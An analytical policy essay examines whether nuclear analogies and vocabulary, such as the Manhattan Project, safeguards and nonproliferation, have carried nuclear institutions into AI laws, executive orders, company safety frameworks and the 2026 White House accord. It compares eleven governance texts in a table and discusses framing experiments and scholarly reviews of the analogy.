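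Who bears the burden of proof matters more. An applicant for a reactor licence had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, so an unresolved doubt counted against the applicant. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that puts the burden on the government. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), officials could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a judge in Washington would decide. That would protect a developer from an order like the one Anthropic received in June, which came without an explanation of the danger. It would also let through a model that nobody understood well enough to call either safe or imminently dangerous, and OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly applied their own thresholds to models like that.

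The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. During those 18 months, a regulator would have to rely on emergency orders, which are a poor substitute for routine testing, for several generations of models.

The Commerce Department may be a poor place for a regulator. It exists to promote American business, so it would face a conflict between promotion and regulation similar to the one that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. But it already has CAISI's testers and the officials who run chip export controls. An independent commission would avoid the conflict but take longer to set up.

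### Who would own a "Manhattan Project" for AI

The Manhattan Project is the clearest American example of a state building a technology for itself. The Army ran it, the government owned the plants, and companies such as DuPont built and operated them under contract. If officials who compare AI development to the project meant the comparison literally, they would be proposing that the government own the leading AI models.

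References to the Manhattan Project in US AI policy have mostly meant something less than state control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the project to win the race for advanced AI. Its more detailed recommendations were for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have made the government a very large customer, and for priority in obtaining supplies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes his department's claim that AI is "the next Manhattan Project". The order that created the Genesis Mission compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the wartime project. None of these statements involved transferring a company or a commercial model to the state.

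The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues on security grounds for comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, but draws different lessons from it. The article credits the project's success to talent and steady research funding, and warns that China is applying those lessons while the United States risks forgetting them. A government could follow this advice by funding universities and admitting foreign scientists, without owning any AI models.

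Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger argument for state control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI work within a few years, because he thought no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies or should decide alone how to use them. He is right that companies are poorly equipped to resist a foreign intelligence service. But the Manhattan Project had armed guards, isolated sites and censored mail, and Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

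The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She says three parts of the comparison deserve much closer study: the Manhattan Project framing, nuclear safety, and the command of nuclear weapons. She wants policymakers to give the government time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is hard to do in a wartime race.

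Gibbons does accept one use of the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide almost alone to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. In both cases, she writes, members of the public and national leaders have objected to giving one person so much power. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person has to agree to a launch.

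This argument supports some state control but is a weak case for state ownership. If the government took over the leading laboratories, decisions would pass from a few executives to the president, whose sole authority over nuclear weapons worries these critics. Licensing or mandatory testing would add a second decision-maker without removing the executives.

Gibbons also quotes two other experts, who observe that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose technology that can be improved. The Army never had to decide whether to sell plutonium to the public, but a government that owned a leading AI laboratory would have to decide whether to sell each model. If it kept the models secret, it would give up most of their civilian value. Continuing to sell them would require the same safeguards against misuse that a private company needs.

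## Did the words bring the institutions with them?

American officials who compared AI to the Manhattan Project did not propose taking over an AI company, so people can evidently use a nuclear comparison without wanting a nuclear institution. Critics such as Gibbons, and Horowitz and Kahn in AI Frontiers, still worry about the comparison's effect on policy. If nuclear language does shape policy, it should be possible to find an arrangement modeled on nuclear policy in an AI policy document and trace it back to that language.

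### What would count as evidence

A nuclear word brought an institution with it if the drafters who used it chose an arrangement, such as state ownership or a running account of materials, that they would not have chosen had they used a different word. Finding the word and the arrangement in the same text does not show that this happened.

The rival explanation is that similar problems produce similar designs. A government that wants to keep something dangerous but useful out of the wrong hands will probably think of licences, records and inspectors, whatever it calls them. Britain licensed and inspected explosives factories under an act of 1875. So an AI bill may include licences and inspectors without any influence from plutonium controls.

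Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than shared sensible ones, because two drafters can easily arrive at a sensible detail separately. The same comma is missing from both the G7's code and the EU's AI Act, which suggests copying. No AI law or company framework covered here shares an arbitrary detail like that with the NPT or the IAEA's model safeguards agreement.

The same test does show copying among AI texts. The 2023 executive order, the Diffusion rule, California's SB 53, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Nothing about the technology makes that figure better than 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, so the later drafters almost certainly took it from the earlier ones.

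### Definitions, agencies and experts

The most direct way for a word to bring an institution into a text is for drafters to copy a legal definition along with the duties attached to it. AI lawmakers have done this, mostly with material from AI companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". A published safety framework is one of four measures it identifies as recurring in American and foreign legislation. Developers were already writing such frameworks in 2023, and California made them compulsory for large developers two years later. In this case a word did bring an established practice into law, but the word and the practice both came from the companies that the law regulates.

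Drafters can also give the work to an agency that already has nuclear practices. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put AI evaluation in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would develop "containment protocols", and its test data would inform standards and licensing procedures. The department has guarded weapons secrets for decades, so it would probably run such a programme differently from a department that promotes trade.

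But the choice of agency seems to follow the hazard more than the vocabulary. President Biden's order gave the Energy Department the job of testing AI models for nuclear risks because the cleared specialists work there. In June 2026, when the main worry was hacking, President Trump's order gave the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models to cover. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* emphasises similar practical assets, including secure computing facilities and expertise in cybersecurity and CBRN defence.

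Specialists who move between the fields are another possible route. A Federation of American Scientists report (FAS, 2026) describes a meeting where experts discussed what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age and how AI might reduce nuclear risks. Nuclear specialists Ankit Panda and Austin Long wrote the background papers. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between experts on verification. Researchers have also adapted nuclear methods directly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades companies on 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance.

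Nuclear specialists, however, have not consistently argued for nuclear-style institutions for AI. Panda is one of the better-known critics of the nuclear comparison, and Robichaud, who funds nuclear security work, doubts that the model fits AI. People who understand how the IAEA works know how much it depends on things that AI lacks. The 65 criteria derive more clearly from nuclear work, but they produce scores that a company is free to ignore.

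Even specialists can use nuclear language without bringing in the institutions it came from. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, takes its title from President Reagan's motto for arms control with the Soviet Union. SB 53 concerns a state government and the companies it regulates, not rival powers. The title is good because readers recognise it, which may be the most common reason for using a nuclear phrase.

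### Beasts, viruses and policy

Finally, a word may change how people see a problem, so that some solutions begin to look natural. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that comparisons between AI and nuclear war risk reproducing the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. On this view, someone who thinks of AI as a bomb will focus on a single sudden disaster and overlook damage that accumulates.

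The best-known experiments on this kind of effect concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. One version described crime as "a beast" ravaging the city and another as "a virus", with the same crime figures in both. In one experiment, 71% of those who read "beast" proposed more enforcement, such as extra police or longer sentences, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Most of the others proposed social reform.

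Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics instead. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, after people had read the figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor worked by shaping how readers organised the information that followed.

Later results were mixed. In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues published four follow-up experiments, which added a version of the report with no metaphor. Two of the four also asked people about their preferences before they read anything. They found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but that the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments that found the effect again. They argued that American opinion about crime had shifted since the original study, so researchers needed to measure again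 which solutions people associated with each metaphor. A single word can probably change people's policy preferences under some conditions, but the effect seems fragile.

Survey researchers have so far not tested whether nuclear terms affect people's views on AI rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in which participants chose between packages of rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The packages varied in features such as whether a public authority or the industry itself was in charge. The results show which features people want, but not whether calling the rules "nonproliferation" would change their answers, because the researchers introduced each subject with a balanced account of its benefits and risks.

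Officials who write AI policy differ from people reading about Addison for the first time because they work on a text for weeks or months, with lawyers who ask what each term means and lobbyists who object to particular clauses. By the time they reach the section on enforcement, they have read much more than the metaphor, and the original experiments suggest that a word has less effect on people who already have the facts. Addison was also fictional, so nobody had an opinion about it beforehand, whereas AI is already a familiar worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

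Experience in government doesn't make people immune to framing, though. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues published experiments on serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the same outcomes were presented as gains or as losses, and they were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common errors of judgement. The experiments did not test metaphors, but they make it hard to assume that metaphors don't influence professionals.

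Framing probably has more influence before drafting starts, when a minister or legislator decides from a short briefing whether to legislate at all. Apparently nobody has run an experiment to test this. One could give legislative staff the same AI bill with two summaries, one in nuclear terms and one in product-safety terms, and ask what they would change.

### Eleven texts compared

Without such an experiment, the texts are the main evidence. A recent American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), comes closest to what the causal claim predicts. It would treat AI as the United States already treats "nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens, and weapons systems". Within six months, federal agencies, including the Energy Department's laboratories, would publish a scale of AI hazard levels modelled partly on the department's categories for nuclear facilities. Each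 level would have its own required protections. Federal examiners with full access to models and buildings would work inside the leading companies, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and large banks.

The proposal clearly borrows both rules and an institution from nuclear regulation, but it leaves out the part that makes the nuclear scheme easy to apply. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 was enough to put a building in the lowest nuclear category, and 900 grams moved it up to the next. An engineer could work out the category from an inventory. The AI scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, none of which has a quantity an examiner could weigh. The agencies would have to invent a measure, and the companies' own thresholds show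 how hard that is.

The proposal calls for "weapons-grade accountability" for military AI. In nuclear usage, "weapons-grade" describes the composition of uranium or plutonium, but here it only means "strict".

Counting words would be a poor way to find such cases. In AGORA's copies, the Diffusion rule uses "nonproliferation" once and the Seoul commitments use "safeguards" twice, so a count would rank the commitments higher, even though only the rule resembled a nuclear control.

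The table therefore compares the texts' provisions as well as their wording. The coding is the author's reading, and no second reader has checked it. Others could reasonably disagree, especially about the column on copied rules, because a rule can resemble a nuclear one without being copied from it.

| Text | Nuclear terms | Rules copied from nuclear practice | Body in charge | Inputs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
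| China's generative AI measures (August 2023) | None | None | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies | None |
| Developers' safety frameworks (since September 2023) | CBRN, "safeguards" | None | The developers | Sometimes computation, to decide when to test |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | CBRN, "nonproliferation" | None | Commerce Department for reports; Energy Department for nuclear tests | Training computation, size of clusters |
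| EU AI Act (August 2024) | CBRN, in a recital | None; most come from product safety | European Commission and national authorities | Training computation |
| AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | Almost none | Probably none, despite the resemblance | Commerce Department | Chips and training computation |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | CBRN | None | State attorney general and emergency services office | Training computation |
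| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | "Containment", also a term in biology | None | Energy Department | Training computation |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | None for model reviews | None | National Security Agency | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | CBRN | None | Commerce Department, through private verifiers | Training computation |
| White House accord (September 2026) | None in its four commitments | None; they come from company auditing | The companies and their boards | None |
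| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026 proposal) | "Safeguards", "weapons-grade" | Hazard categories, resident examiners | Federal examiners | None |

Only the 2026 proposal clearly copies nuclear rules, and it is not law. The texts that use a quantitative measure mostly use training computation, to decide which companies have duties. None of them requires a material balance. The FRONTIER Act also uses financial thresholds. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, its July version treated a developer as "large" if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Nuclear inspectors do not need such a test, because 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous in a poor state as in a rich one.

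### Nuclear words without the state, and the reverse

AI companies' safety frameworks are the clearest case of nuclear vocabulary being adopted without state control. Several of the twelve frameworks that METR compares use "CBRN", and most use "safeguards", but the companies still write and apply the policies themselves. If adopting the vocabulary led to state control, some sign of it should have appeared in the frameworks after three years.

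Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration is weak evidence that the vocabulary brought institutions with it. The "N" in CBRN did lead a private company to a nuclear weapons agency, but a company that described the same danger in plain English would have needed the same agency, because the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret.

China's generative AI measures are the reverse case. Seven agencies issued them in July 2023, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Companies must uphold "core socialist values", use lawful sources of training data and register their algorithms with the state if their services could sway public opinion. The measures exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China.

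Chinese officials also set numerical limits for AI, but these measure forbidden speech rather than the things nuclear accountants would count. A technical standard from February 2024 requires a company to draw at least 4,000 items at random from its training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. The company must then put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The state can back these limits by keeping a product off the market, while most American AI texts contain no numerical limits with that kind of backing. The regulations that the standard supports contain no nuclear vocabulary.

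The Chinese case shows that a state can control AI strictly without using nuclear words. It is weaker evidence about what such words would do elsewhere, because the Chinese government already controlled the internet and would have supervised chatbots whatever they were called. American officials have fewer powers and face stronger courts, so language that makes a threat sound like a matter of national security could matter more in the United States. But the history since 2023 offers little support for this. The American text with the most nuclear vocabulary, the 2023 order, called for reports from the largest developers. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on ordinary export controls.

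### Borrowing from product safety

The EU's AI Act is an example of borrowed words that did bring institutions with them. As Hatz notes, the Act draws on product-safety law, and it often copies that law almost word for word. A 2008 EU decision on product rules defined "placing on the market" as "the first making available of a product" on the European market. The AI Act uses the same definition but replaces "a product" with "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model".

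The EU AI Act borrows terms from EU product law, and many of the institutions came with them. A company that places a high-risk system on the market has to carry out a "conformity assessment" and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and chargers. For some products, an accredited testing firm, known as a "notified body", must do the assessment. National "market surveillance authorities" can order a dangerous system off the market. These firms and authorities existed before the Act, and the terms already had legal meanings that the drafters could rely on. The Act also has a "Union safeguard procedure", unrelated to nuclear safeguards, in which the European Commission decides whether a country was right to restrict a product.

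The Act adopted the institutions of product safety only in part. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as software that sorts job applications, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself. The most capable general-purpose models did not resemble products, so they needed a different approach. For these, the drafters used the term "systemic risk", familiar from banking, and gave supervision to the Commission.

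Nuclear words have had none of these advantages in AI law. The IAEA's definitions are in agreements with states, and an AI statute has no reason to refer to them. The agency has no authority over software companies, and no existing inspectorate is available to take on the work, as Europe's testing firms were. A legislature that borrowed a nuclear term and wanted the matching institution would have to create that institution itself.

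### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, takes its language from company auditing. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four parts. Developers should have "robust internal controls" that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models' alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run these controls. An outside auditor should verify that they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the team, read the auditors' reports and ensure that problems are corrected.

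Corporate finance has a similar arrangement. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made managers assess their internal controls over financial reporting, required outside auditors to report on that assessment, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the auditors. It also created a public body to inspect and discipline auditors, because Enron's auditor had approved its accounts.

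The accord has versions of the first three arrangements but no body to supervise the auditors. Like many AI documents that use "safeguards", it borrows a term from an established field without the outside authority that made the term reliable there. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to nuclear language. Companies will accept a demanding term from any field more readily than a body with power over them.

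The president called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also called it "morally binding". The one-page accord has no court to interpret it, as constitutions generally do, although Basu notes that it mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

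Stan (2026) has since reported some of the missing detail in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In early December, the companies agreed to set up their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee by the same date. The auditors are therefore due to be hired a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check against. The commitments remain voluntary and include no deadline for finishing an audit.

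The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have supplied the missing supervisor. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a Commerce Department official would oversee the licensed verifiers. The largest developers would have to retain a verifier and give it unredacted material, and each violation of the Act could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill would create a real institution, modeled on auditing and described without nuclear terms other than CBRN.

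### A new name for the same thing

On the day the companies signed the accord, President Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in official correspondence and documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as replacing the term "artificial intelligence".

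The legal definition did not change, because a president cannot amend a statute by order. Federal law (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human objectives. President Trump's own order of January 2025 relied on that definition (Federal Register, 2025). Basu reports that Trump has asked Congress to put the new term into law.

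Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The statutory definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so under the order a federal agency may now have to describe its spam filter as "super intelligence", although it has no new duties as a result. The order is therefore an unusually clear example of changing terminology without changing the rules, and a more extreme one than any nuclear borrowing.

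The new name could still cause trouble later. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department plan for "artificial superintelligence". If every federal document uses "super intelligence" for ordinary software, Congress will find it harder to say which systems should trigger such a plan. Nobody can yet use the order to measure how a new name affects policy. Only about ten weeks have passed, and the administration signed the accord and renamed the technology on the same day, so their effects would be difficult to separate.

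### Is the comparison still worth making?

Nuclear words have rarely brought nuclear institutions into AI law, but Hatz finds that scholars can still use the comparison in several ways that do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons. She sorts the 43 works in her review by the problem they address, from the early control of a new technology to domestic safety rules.

One use of the borrowed vocabulary is analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", their name for deterrence by the threat of sabotage. Hatz also discusses a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for patents. In the model, spending on safety can increase overall danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. The nuclear part of the model contributed to that result, even though AI differs from a bomb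 in most other respects.

Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they succeed, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. This warning depends on how secrets leak, and would hold for any technology that several states wanted badly.

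The third use is to make ambitious ideas respectable. In the 1940s Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an official American report then called for states to give up a great deal of sovereignty to achieve it. Hatz thinks this precedent makes it easier to discuss equally bold plans for AI, such as an international monopoly over computing power. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, propose an "NPT+" that would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, under rules about its use and a promise to share the benefits.

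Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, are more sceptical, and titled their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy". In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion from October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) ask why leading figures in AI so often compare it to nuclear weapons, and what eight decades of nuclear governance can and cannot teach about a very different technology. They argue that the harder and more urgent work is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

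The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because one of the uses of nuclear history that Hatz defends is listing what it cannot teach. They mainly discuss different people. Hatz reviews researchers who chose a specific treaty, agency or period and worked out its implications. The leading figures whom LaRoche and Panda discuss are usually less precise. People who say AI needs its own IAEA rarely explain whether it would inspect every country or only those without the most advanced models.

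The design of Hatz's review also limits what it can prove. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in any depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI. That was sensible for a review of lessons, but it selected authors who had found the comparison productive. Her results show that the analogy helps careful scholars think, but they cannot show that it helps officials decide. She also acknowledges that nobody can rerun history without the bomb.

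Her third use can most easily serve opposing aims. If the nuclear precedent can make a world monopoly over computing power discussable, it can do the same for a secret national crash programme, which is roughly what Gibbons fears. Hatz observes that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk, while the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles draw on other traditions. The comparison seems to have influenced what people propose far more than what legislatures pass.

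Nuclear history gives LaRoche and Panda some support on the order in which to build domestic and international controls. Congress decided in 1946 who could own fissionable material in the United States, twenty-two years before states signed the NPT. American diplomats proposed the Baruch Plan that same year, before the domestic system was running, and the plan failed, though mostly for other reasons. An American president who agreed to an "IAEA for AI" today would be promising foreign inspectors access to companies that no federal regulator has clear authority to inspect.
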